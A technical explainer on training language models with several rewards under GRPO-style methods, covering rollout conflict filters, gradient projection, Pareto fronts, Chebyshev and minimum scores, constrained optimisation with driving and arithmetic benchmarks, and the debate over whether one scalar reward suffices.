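Liu and colleagues at Alibaba tracked the share of conflicting rollouts during training. In tool calling with two rewards, conflicts in some models occurred mostly early and fell quickly, while in others they lasted longer or peaked later. Adding a third reward raised the share early in training. In training for helpfulness and harmlessness, conflicts persisted throughout.

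The tool-calling pattern probably comes from the length reward, which in this task encourages long reasoning and reaches its maximum at 512 words. Once every response in a group is that long, they all get the same length score, so length can't conflict with another reward. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores are continuous and have no such shared maximum.

In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted the rollouts that GD²PO discarded over 200 steps of training Qwen3-1.7B. With two rewards, GD²PO discarded 35,937 of about 410,000 rollouts, or 9%. In a separate run with three rewards, it discarded 58,689, or 14%.

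The more rewards there are, the more often they conflict by chance. Suppose the rewards are independent and a rollout is equally likely to be above or below average on each. The probability that it is above average on at least one and below average on another is $1-2^{1-M}$ for $M$ rewards, which is 50% with two rewards, 75% with three and 97% with six. With six rewards, the sign filter would therefore discard nearly every rollout. The shares in training are much lower, partly because real rewards often tie or move together.

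### Does filtering improve the model?

The Alibaba team trained three models on about 4,000 tool-calling examples, with four responses per prompt, and tested them on API-Bank, a benchmark with 597 questions. The rewards were correctness and length. The table shows the percentage of correct tool calls, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations. The baseline is the better of plain-sum GRPO and GDPO.

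| Model | Best baseline | Sign filter | Signal-to-noise filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 ± 3.2 | 53.0 ± 4.0 | 52.4 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6 ± 2.0 | 62.9 ± 1.6 | 62.4 ± 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 ± 3.1 | 58.8 ± 5.0 | 58.8 ± 5.1 |

The sign filter gained 1.3 to 1.7 points, or eight to ten questions. Each gain is smaller than the standard deviation of either method. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points for the 3B model and more than 2 points for the others. No single comparison is convincing, although the sign filter scored higher in all three.

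When format was added as a third reward, the signal-to-noise filter beat the best baseline by 0.7, 0.5 and 2 points on the same models. The sign filter was 0.9 points below the baseline on the smallest model. This fits the calculation above, since a strict rule flags more accidental disagreements as the number of rewards grows.

To test more directly whether conflicting rollouts teach the 3B model less, the team trained it on only half of the rollouts for each prompt, either those with the highest signal-to-noise ratios or those with the lowest. Accuracy was 61.8% with the high-ratio half, 60.7% with the low-ratio half and 61.6% with GDPO on all rollouts. The order supports the filter, but the gaps are small. Training on the low-ratio half, which has the most cancellation, gave accuracy only 0.9 points below training on all rollouts.

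Xu and colleagues tested GD²PO again on newer models, with one run per setting. On Qwen3-1.7B it beat the best baseline by 1.5 points with two rewards and 1.3 with three. On Qwen3-4B it was 0.8 points below the best baseline in both settings. The gain may depend on the model, or it may be too small for single runs to detect reliably.

The sign filter raised the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores from 5.76 to 5.81 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 5.60 to 5.70 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both scores were higher than with GDPO on all three test sets for both models, so the filter did not raise one score by lowering the other. However, these results have no standard deviations, and the scores come from the same reward models used in training.

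When the Qwen model had eight rollouts per prompt instead of four, the sign filter's lead over GDPO fell from 0.10 to 0.02, with scores of 5.72 and 5.70. Conflicts were generally more common in the larger groups, so the lead should have grown if conflicts themselves hurt training. The filter may be helping mainly with the noise of small groups, in which case it is a substitute for sampling more rollouts that takes less compute.

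### What the filter throws away

When rewards conflict, the model learns which to favour from responses that score above average on one and below average on the other. Suppose a user asks for pranks to play on a neighbour. A list of pranks is more helpful than average and slightly more harmful, while a refusal is less helpful and less harmful. The sign filter discards both, so the model learns only from responses that are no worse than average on both rewards or no better on both. It gets no direct training on how much risk is acceptable in a helpful answer.

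The sign filter also makes the weights matter much less. No retained rollout has advantages of opposite signs, so its total advantage has the same sign under any positive weights. Doubling the weight on harmlessness changes how strongly the update raises or lowers a response's probability, but not which of the two it does. With the signal-to-noise filter, a heavily weighted reward can still determine the direction of the update. If the second reward in the opening example has ten times the weight, the advantages become 1.5 and −14 and the ratio rises to 0.81. Even a threshold of 0.8 then keeps the rollout, and the update makes it less likely.

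The prank question comes from the Alibaba team's case studies. The model trained with the sign filter advised against all pranks and suggested helping with the neighbours' chores. The GDPO model allowed safe, harmless ones. The team judges the first answer better because it sets a clearer boundary, but a user who wanted a harmless joke would disagree. One example cannot show that the filter caused the difference.

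Xu and colleagues propose recovering some of the lost information by comparing pairs of responses. They also tested whether the sign filter's decisions depend on the other responses in the group. They used a partly trained Qwen3-1.7B to generate four responses to each of 128 prompts, and recorded which responses the filter would discard. They then added 60 more responses to each group without changing the original four. Over repeated draws, 16% of the decisions changed with two rewards and 27% with three.

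This happens because the filter compares each score with the group's average. The same 200-word response has a positive length advantage if its peers average 180 words and a negative one if they average 220. Replacing the other three responses in a group of four changed 9% of decisions with two rewards and 16% with three. In groups of 64, replacing the peers changed 5% and 6%. Larger groups give steadier decisions, but both teams used groups of four for most of their training.

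The second check covered the responses that the filter discarded during training. With two rewards, 23% of them contained exactly the right tool call, and with three rewards 27% did. A fully correct call cannot score below average on correctness, so in the two-reward run the filter must have discarded these responses because their reasoning was shorter than average. Few developers would want to ignore a correct answer for that reason. The audit does not give the share of correct calls among the retained responses, so it is unclear whether the filter removes correct answers more or less often than wrong ones.

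### Adjusting the gradients instead

Another group of methods keeps every rollout and deals with conflicts between the gradients. The simplest is projection, which PCGrad (short for projecting conflicting gradients) introduced for models that learn several tasks. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ conflict, it removes from $g_i$ the part that points against $g_j$:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j$$

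What remains is at right angles to $g_j$, so to a first approximation a small step along it leaves reward j unchanged.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The gradient of correctness is (1, 0) and that of readability is (−1.8, 2.4), which is three times as long and at an angle of 127° to the first. The table gives the direction each rule produces and the rate at which each reward changes along it. The overall size of these rates depends on the learning rate, so the ratio between the last two columns matters more than their values.

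| Rule | Direction | Correctness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−0.8, 2.4) | −0.8 | 7.2 |
| Projection, correctness first | (1, 2.4) | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Projection of both gradients | (0.64, 2.88) | 0.64 | 5.8 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.42, 0.49) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| GAPO | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The plain sum makes correctness worse because the readability gradient is longer. Every other rule improves both rewards. But the plain sum raises the total fastest for a step of a given length, so a developer who wants to maximise that total has no reason to prefer the other rules. Those rules suit a developer who does not trust the weights and would rather not make any reward worse.

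Multiple-gradient descent looks for the shortest vector that a weighted average of the gradients can produce:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\lVert\sum_i\alpha_i g_i\Big\rVert^2,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

If the shortest vector is zero, the model is Pareto stationary. Otherwise, a small enough step along it improves every reward, and all the rewards with a non-zero $\alpha_i$ improve at the same rate. Li and colleagues see this as a weakness, because a reward that is almost at its best limits progress on one that could still improve a lot. Gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO) therefore divides each gradient by its length before solving the problem. Each reward then improves in proportion to the length of its original gradient, which is why readability improves three times as fast in the table.

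With two rewards, GAPO's rule amounts to giving both gradients the same length and adding them, because the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length is always their midpoint. This resembles separate normalisation, except that it equalises the gradients instead of the scores.

In the Mistral experiment, multiple-gradient descent scored 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness, so GAPO's main gain over it was almost two points of harmlessness. A version of GAPO that accepts user preferences usually did better than training on a weighted sum of the rewards when the preferences were fairly balanced, and slightly worse when one reward had 80% of the weight. These experiments used PPO rather than GRPO, and the scores came from the same reward models used in training. GPT-4o, as a separate judge, also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF, an earlier method that treats safety as a constraint.

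### Projection on robots and its cost for language models

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) applies projection to simulated robots. Robot controllers often have ten or more rewards, some for the task and others for smooth or efficient movement. The paper's method, GCR-PPO, predicts a separate value for each reward, uses it to compute a separate advantage and gradient, and then projects the gradients. If a task reward conflicts with a movement reward, only the movement reward's gradient changes. If two task rewards or two movement rewards conflict, the method projects both gradients.

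GCR-PPO scored higher than ordinary PPO on 10 of 13 standard tasks, with an average gain of 4.6% (the difference divided by the mean of the two scores). Gains tended to be larger on tasks with more gradient conflicts (rank correlation 0.74). This correlation is better evidence that conflicts matter than the average gain alone, though 13 tasks is a small sample.

The priority rule mattered more than projection on harder tasks. Munn and colleagues gave running and throwing tasks as many as six extra objectives for style and timing. GCR-PPO, which combines projection with priorities, beat PPO by 79.7% on running and 2.6% on throwing. Without the priorities, it still beat PPO by 30.5% on running but did 65% worse than PPO on throwing. Removing the priorities made almost no difference on the 13 standard tasks. A developer who uses projection therefore still has to decide which rewards come first.

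GRPO would not need the separate value predictions, so most of the extra computation and memory would go to the gradients. A straightforward implementation runs one backward pass for each reward, instead of one for the summed reward, and has to store the resulting gradients. At two bytes per number, one gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, so six take 84, which is more than one of the 80-gigabyte processors in the GD²PO experiments can hold. Developers can split the gradients across several processors, but they also need that memory for the model and its rollouts.

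Li and colleagues avoided most of this overhead by using only the gradients of the model's last layer. The guarantee that every reward improves then applies only to that layer, because two rewards whose gradients agree there can still have conflicting gradients in earlier layers.

Projection also has to compare every pair of gradients, and the number of pairs grows from 3 with three rewards to 45 with ten. On the robot tasks, GCR-PPO slowed training by up to 54%, nearly all of it from resolving conflicts between gradients. That figure does not carry over directly to language models, which have far larger networks and spend much of their training time generating rollouts. GD²PO needs no extra backward passes because it works with scores that GDPO has already computed, but it spends time generating rollouts that it then discards.

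## Can a weighted sum reach every acceptable trade-off?

Filtering rollouts and projecting gradients change how training handles conflicts between rewards, but the weighted sum may still be the wrong goal. Even if training always found the model with the highest weighted sum, the developer could choose between trade-offs only by changing the weights, and some acceptable trade-offs might not have the highest sum under any weights.

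### Where a straight line cannot touch

Each achievable outcome is a point on a graph with one reward on each axis. The Pareto front is the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where neither reward can rise without the other falling.

All outcomes with the same weighted sum $w_1r_1+w_2r_2$ lie on a straight line with slope $-w_1/w_2$. Sliding this line up and to the right raises the sum, so the last achievable outcome it touches has the highest sum. Changing the weights changes the slope. Every point where the front bulges outwards is the last one touched at some slope, but a point inside a dent never is, because the line always goes on to touch a point on one side of the dent. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) is the standard reference for this geometry.

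Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three places. Two each hold a single mineral, and the third holds both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If the yields are plotted with one mineral on each axis and the third place falls below the straight line joining the other two, no prices per kilo would make it the most valuable choice, so a weighted sum can't represent the owner's preference.

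### Three responses

Suppose a model can translate a sentence in three ways, and each translation is scored on accuracy and readability, in that order. One is accurate but unreadable (1, 0), one is readable but wrong (0, 1), and one is a passable compromise (0.4, 0.4). No translation matches or beats another on both rewards, so all three are on the Pareto front.

Suppose accuracy has a weight of w and readability a weight of 1 − w. The accurate translation then totals w, the readable one 1 − w, and the compromise 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the compromise never has the highest total. It beats the accurate translation when w is below 0.4 and the readable one when w is above 0.6, but no w lets it beat both. If it had scored (0.6, 0.6), it would have had the highest total at any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

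The table gives the advantages when the three translations form one group and the rewards have equal weights. In the last column, each translation's score is the smaller of its two rewards.

| Rewards | Plain-sum GRPO | Separate normalisation | GRPO on the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.58 | 0.13 | −0.58 |
| 0, 1 | 0.58 | 0.13 | −0.58 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | −1.15 | −0.26 | 1.15 |

Separate normalisation doesn't rescue the compromise, because within one group it is still a weighted sum. Scoring by the minimum reverses every sign.

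### A model can mix its responses

However, a language model samples its responses at random, so it need not settle on one of the three. If it gives the accurate translation half the time and the readable one the other half, its average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both rewards.

The average of a reward is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r_i(y)$, where π(y) is the probability of response y. This is linear in the probabilities, so mixing two policies mixes their averages in the same proportions. The achievable averages therefore form a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Its boundary has no inward dents that a weighted sum cannot reach. In the example, the set is a triangle whose outer edge joins the accurate and the readable translation, and the compromise is the inner corner.

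Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same for problems with many steps, provided that the numbers of states and actions are finite and the policy can choose actions at random. They also prove that any policy with Pareto-optimal averages maximises a weighted sum for some set of non-negative weights. For more than a decade, researchers had believed that the set of achievable averages could have dents, and that weighted sums therefore missed parts of the front. Roijers and colleagues had already shown that mixtures of policies can fill these dents. A real network has limited capacity and may not represent every mixture exactly, but a developer could always choose at random between two trained models.

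Choosing the right weights is still hard. At w = 0.5, every mixture of the accurate and the readable translation has the same weighted sum, so the weights don't favour half-and-half over any other mixture. At w = 0.51, the best policy always gives the accurate translation, and at 0.49 it always gives the readable one. Lu and colleagues find that, in general, nearly all weights lead to a corner of the achievable set, and that a tiny error in the remaining weights also leads to a corner.

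Their remedy is to add a bonus for randomness, such as the entropy of the policy, to every reward. The best policy then has a unique set of averages, which changes smoothly as the weights change. On four simulated robot tasks, their method earned higher weighted returns than earlier ones across randomly drawn weights, and its training runs differed less from one another. But the bonus also distorts the goal. In the jumping robot task, the strongest bonus they tried lowered final performance.

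### What the Kullback–Leibler penalty changes

GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model has a similar effect. Let R(y) be the weighted total for response y and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. On one prompt, ignoring clipping, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Writing R(y) as $\beta\ln e^{R(y)/\beta}$ combines the two sums into one:

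$$-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}}$$

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best policy.

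With weights of 0.5 each, the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. If β = 0.1 and the reference model gives each translation a probability of one third, the new probabilities are in the ratio $e^5 : e^5 : e^4$. The accurate and the readable translation get 42% each and the compromise gets 16%. Changing the weights to 0.51 and 0.49 moves the first two only to 46% and 38%, so the probabilities no longer jump between corners.

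The penalty slows the loss of the compromise but does not make it a goal. For any reference model, the compromise's odds against either rival fall to $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of their value under that model. If the reference model gave the compromise a probability of 80%, training would reduce it to 60%, and it would still be the most common response. With β = 0.01 and the uniform reference, its probability would fall to 0.002%. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β, so the overall size of the weights matters too.

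This formula fits Dr. GRPO better than plain-sum GRPO, which divides the rewards' part of the update by the standard deviation σ of the totals. The division makes the rewards stronger relative to the penalty, as if β had become βσ. Here the totals are only 0.1 apart, so in a large group σ is at most 0.05, and with β = 0.1 the effective β is at most 0.005. The compromise would therefore almost disappear.

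### Good averages or good responses

Whether the half-and-half model is better than the compromise depends on what the developer wants to be good. Let **r** be the list of rewards and u a utility function that turns it into one number. A developer can apply u to the average rewards or average the utilities of single responses:

$$u\big(\mathbb E[\mathbf r]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb E\big[u(\mathbf r)\big]$$

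Researchers call these scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. If u is a weighted sum, the two are equal, so a developer who adds up rewards doesn't have to choose between them. If u is the minimum, the two rank the policies in opposite orders.

| Policy | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Always the compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Half accurate, half readable | 0.5 | 0 |

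*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the difference with a treatment plan that trades a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own result, not the average over all patients. Roijers and colleagues add that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, even if the averages are good. Similarly, a user who receives an unreadable translation isn't helped by the next user's readable one. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes averaging the utilities as naturally risk-aware, because a bad result counts in full before any good result can offset it.

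Averages are sometimes the right target. For example, a developer may want a story generator to write as many sad endings as happy ones, a goal that only a collection of stories can meet.

GRPO can pursue either goal. To average the utilities, the program computes u for each rollout and treats it as an ordinary reward. To improve the utility of the averages, training needs a weighted sum whose weights follow the current averages:

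$$\nabla u(\bar{\mathbf r})=\sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial \bar r_i}\,\nabla \bar r_i$$

One rule of this kind, by He and colleagues, maximises the product of the average rewards under some conditions. It would rank the half-and-half model, with a product of 0.25, above the compromise, with a product of 0.16.

If u is the minimum, the rule above puts all the weight on whichever average is lowest. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead finds the highest weighted sum a policy can reach under each set of weights, then picks the weights for which that sum is lowest. In the example, the highest sum is the larger of w and 1 − w, which is lowest at w = 0.5. At that point it equals 0.5, the minimum of the half-and-half model's averages.

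### Scores that are not sums

Scoring each response by its minimum reward is the simplest way to favour a compromise. With the uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the closed form gives the compromise 96% of the probability instead of 16%. When every reward is 0 or 1, the minimum is 1 only if all the rewards are 1. *LANG* uses this rule for its language, format and answer rewards.

The minimum ignores improvements in every reward but the lowest, so (0.4, 0.9) ties with (0.4, 0.4). The rewards must also be on a common scale, because a reward marked out of 100 would almost never be the lowest. If every rollout in a group scores zero on at least one reward, every minimum is zero and the group contributes nothing.

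The Chebyshev function fixes the ties. The developer picks an ideal point **p**, usually the best conceivable score on each reward, and penalises the largest weighted distance from it:

$$u(\mathbf r)=-\max_i w_i\,|p_i-r_i|-\epsilon\sum_i w_i\,|p_i-r_i|$$

The second term, with a very small ε, breaks ties in favour of the response that is better on the remaining rewards. With the ideal at (1, 1) and equal weights of 0.5, the largest distance is 0.5 for both the accurate and the readable translation and 0.3 for the compromise, so the compromise wins. It keeps winning until the weight on accuracy falls below about 0.375 or rises above about 0.625. Roijers and colleagues cite a proof that every Pareto-optimal policy is the best one for some choice of these weights, so policies in the dents can now be reached. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*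 (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a weighted Chebyshev function into an actor-critic method, which trains a value model alongside the policy.

For a task with several steps, the developer also has to decide when to apply u. Suppose an agent earns (0, 3) on one turn and (3, 0) on the next, and the ideal is (3, 3). The two turns add up to the ideal, so the Chebyshev function gives the total 0, the best possible score. But Roijers and colleagues show that applying the function to each turn and adding the results gives −3.03. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends scoring each step when the combination of rewards at that moment matters in itself, as with a dangerous action, and scoring the whole run when only the complete outcome matters. This problem doesn't arise when a single response gets one score at the end.

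A developer might set a stricter priority, ranking responses by safety and letting helpfulness decide only between equally safe ones. If safety scores come in steps of at least 0.1 and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, a weighted sum produces this order when the safety weight is more than 10 times the helpfulness weight. If safety is scored on a continuous scale, no single score can produce this order, even one that isn't a weighted sum. Each safety level would need its own interval on the number line to hold the helpfulness levels, and a continuous scale has too many levels for their intervals to fit without overlapping.

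Within a finite group, GRPO can rank the rollouts by safety, break ties by helpfulness, and use the ranks as scores. But a learned safety model almost never gives two rollouts exactly the same score, so helpfulness would hardly ever affect the ranking. Treating all rollouts above a safety threshold as equally safe solves this, and the result is close to the gated rewards discussed earlier.

### Constraints instead of weights

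A developer may find it easier to name a limit than a weight, for instance that at most 1% of responses may be harmful. A constrained problem maximises the main reward R while the average of each cost $C_k$ stays at or below a limit $d_k$. The usual method gives each cost a multiplier $\lambda_k$ and looks for a balance point of

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb E[R]-\sum_k\lambda_k\big(\mathbb E[C_k]-d_k\big)$$

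A limit's multiplier rises when the model breaks the limit, which makes the cost count for more, and falls when the model stays within it. At every moment this is still a weighted sum, but the limits set the weights. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) notes that strong duality, which means that the right multipliers recover the constrained optimum, holds under a regularity condition, which roughly requires that some policy stay strictly within every limit.

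A limit on an average still allows the half-and-half model. If the developer requires an average accuracy of at least 0.5 and maximises readability, that model is the best solution. The result changes if the developer instead limits how many responses fail, where a response fails if its accuracy or readability is below 0.4. If each kind of failure is allowed in at most 1% of responses, the accurate and the readable translation can each make up at most 1%, so the compromise must make up at least 98%. Counting failures is a non-linear step applied to each response, which lets the developer reach the trade-off in the dent.

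*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses costs of this kind with GRPO. It makes the multipliers and the weight of the main reward add up to 1, so one constraint can receive almost all the weight without increasing the total. The paper then compares plain-sum GRPO with separate normalisation, counting each cost as a negative reward.

With plain-sum GRPO, the effective multiplier on a normalised cost is $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma$, where σ is the standard deviation of the total and depends on all the multipliers. Girgis and colleagues argue that changing one multiplier therefore also shifts the relative weight of the main reward and the other constraints. This shift occurs only between prompts, because within a group the shared divisor scales every term equally. If all the rollouts for a prompt meet every constraint, only the main reward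 varies, so its weight cancels under plain-sum GRPO but not under separate normalisation, just as the length weight did on problems with no correct answer.

### Driving and arithmetic

The team tested this on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images and text. The constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The main reward combined progress, comfort and similar qualities. The benchmark's own score multiplies the two parts, so one serious violation reduces a scene's score to zero.

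| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the benchmark's score | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Equal fixed weights, separate normalisation | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Tuned fixed weights, separate normalisation | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constraints, plain-sum GRPO | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constraints, separate normalisation | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Constraints, PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 |

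Training the model directly on the benchmark's score lowered that score. The team thinks this happened because a multiplied score gives no signal about anything else once a drive contains a violation. The minimum has the same weakness, so a non-linear score can describe the goal correctly and still be hard to learn from.

Constraints did much better, but normalisation also mattered. With plain-sum GRPO, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on the main reward, progress, approached zero. Yet progress kept rising and the model still missed the target. Prompts on which only the main reward varied would explain this. With separate normalisation, compliance with the same constraint improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell along with its weight.

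Even the best GRPO version did not meet its limits on these test scenes. It stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of the real scenes and 83.0% of the synthetic ones, and it made less progress than the starting model on both. PPO with constraints scored higher on the synthetic scenes, so the gains come more from the constraints than from GRPO. The comparison includes only two sets of fixed weights, and a better set might have closed part of the gap.

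The second test used GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Brevity was the main reward, with correctness, format and an integer answer as constraints. The table lists the share of correct answers, then the average response length in tokens.

| Method | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 | 77.0%, 330 | 76.8%, 127 |
| Constraints, plain-sum GRPO | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
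| Constraints, separate normalisation | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |
| Constraints, PPO | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |

For the two smaller models, constraints with separate normalisation gave more correct answers than GDPO at a similar length. For the largest model, the share of correct answers rose by almost 12 points, but the answers became twice as long. This is a different trade-off from GDPO's, and a developer who mainly wants correct answers would accept it.

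Correctness can be treated as a constraint even though nobody wants it only up to a limit. Girgis and colleagues say that their thresholds are targets meant to stop the model from gaining brevity at the expense of correctness. If the model can never reach a target, the multiplier on that constraint keeps rising until the constraint takes nearly all the weight and brevity hardly counts, so the developer has unintentionally set an ordered priority.

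A smaller experiment shows that a constraint can also bind too tightly. An agent had to cross a grid to a goal while stepping on lava or running its battery low at most 1% of the time. Plain-sum GRPO drove both violations almost to zero early on and kept them there, even though the multipliers were small. Separate normalisation let the violations rise towards the limit. Staying below the limit does no harm in itself, but a developer who sets it at 1% expects the agent to use that freedom if it helps to reach the goal.

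### Is one number enough in principle?

An older dispute about whether a single reward can express every goal underlies these methods. The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, went further and proposed that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward".

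"Reward is enough" defends using a single reward by arguing that one number can already represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. It also argues that a method for the general problem solves the special cases too, while a method built for several objectives usually does not generalise. The paper adds that even a simple reward can demand broad abilities in a complex world. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

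Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reject both premises. Weighted sums miss the inward-curving parts of the front, and no single number can represent a strict order of priorities. They also argue that methods for lists of rewards are the more general ones, because a single reward is a list of length one. An agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt quickly when its goals change, which an agent that has seen only the total lacks the information to do.

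The argument about inward-curving parts counts against weighted sums but not against single numbers in general, since the minimum of the rewards is a single number and selects the compromise. It also fails for average rewards when the policy may be random. The argument from ordered priorities does rule out using any single number, at least on continuous scales.

Other papers examine which goals a single reward can express. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to specify all the conditions a goal must meet. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from this that a single reward cannot express goals with incomparable or incommensurable outcomes. Two outcomes are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good, and incommensurable if no common scale measures both. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves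 that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current situation and not on the history. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that such rewards cannot express most tasks with several objectives.

The limit on history matters less for GRPO with one score per response, because that score can be any function of the whole response's rewards. But no score for single responses can represent a preference for models whose lowest average reward is high. That preference ranks the half-and-half model above both of the models it mixes, whereas the mixture's expected score is an average of their expected scores and so can't be higher than both.

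Vamplew and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that several rewards are easier to specify than one that captures everything, and that a bad decision is easier to explain when the trade-off behind it is visible. They add that maximising a single reward without limit is dangerous, since the pebble collector closely resembles a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up the world's resources. A system with several rewards still needs a rule for choosing between outcomes, and their proposal includes one that people can review and adjust.

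Roijers and colleagues argue for leaving that choice until late because people find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to pick from real alternatives. A committee may be unable to say how many minutes of commuting time a beautiful view is worth, yet still agree on one of several finished transport plans. A developer can likewise choose from real alternatives by training several models with different weights and comparing their responses. If all the models use weighted sums, though, the compromise translation will probably never be among their common responses.

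## How can Pareto comparisons replace the sum within a group?

A developer can use a weighted sum, a minimum or a Chebyshev function to turn each response's rewards into one number before comparing responses. The developer can instead compare two responses reward by reward. One response dominates another, and ranks above it, if it is no worse on every reward and better on at least one. If each is better on some reward, they are incomparable and neither ranks above the other.

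*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three programs and three tests. Program A passes the first two tests, B passes only the third, and C passes only the first. A dominates C, and B is incomparable with both. Counting passed tests would also put A above B, although B passes a test that A fails. A reward only for passing every test would give all three zero.

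Dominance needs no weights. If one response dominates another, it has the higher total under any positive weights. If each is better on some reward, either can have the higher total, depending on the weights. Dominance therefore keeps exactly the rankings that hold under all positive weights. It also doesn't depend on a reward's units or on the other responses in the group.

In the four-rollout example from the first section, dominance ranks five of the six pairs. The correct answer without tags, which had an advantage of zero under plain-sum GRPO, ranks below the correct answer with tags and above the wrong answer without tags. Dominance cannot rank it against the wrong answer with tags.

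### Pairs from discarded rollouts

Xu and colleagues use dominance to recover training signal from responses that GD²PO's conflict filter discards. Their method, GPDPO (group Pareto-dominance policy optimisation), keeps the filter, then looks for pairs where one response dominates the other and the filter discarded at least one of the two. In their GD²PO runs with two rewards, 88% of the discarded responses belonged to such a pair, and in runs with three rewards, 87% did.

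Suppose four responses to a tool-calling prompt score (3, 0.5), (3, 0.6), (−1, 0.7) and (1, 0.9) for correctness and length, with longer reasoning scoring higher on length. The averages are 1.5 and 0.675, so every response is above average on one reward and below average on the other, and the filter discards the whole group. But (3, 0.6) dominates (3, 0.5), and (1, 0.9) dominates (−1, 0.7).

GPDPO first measures how much the policy has changed the probability of a response y since generating it, averaged over the response's tokens:

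$$u(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

For a pair in which $y_w$ dominates $y_l$, the loss is

$$\ell(y_w,y_l)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y_w)-u(y_l)]\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This loss falls as the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. GPDPO averages it over all pairs in the batch, multiplies the average by λ and adds it to GD²PO's usual loss. Both β and λ are 0.1 in the main experiments. If the filter kept one response in a pair, the pair loss changes only the probability of the other, because the usual loss already covers the kept response.

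Just after sampling, every u is zero, and the loss pushes on each response in a pair with strength β/2. The policy generates new responses at every step, so u stays close to zero and the strength stays close to β/2. A discarded response therefore gets a push roughly proportional to the number of responses it dominates minus the number that dominate it. In the earlier group of 16, seven correct, well-formatted answers dominate the other nine, all of which the filter discards. GPDPO restores the push against the eight wrong answers, but it pushes just as hard against the correct answer with bad formatting.

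The table shows accuracy on API-Bank, the tool-calling benchmark from the GD²PO experiments.

| Model and rewards | Plain-sum GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, two rewards | 60.5% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, two rewards | 64.8% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% |
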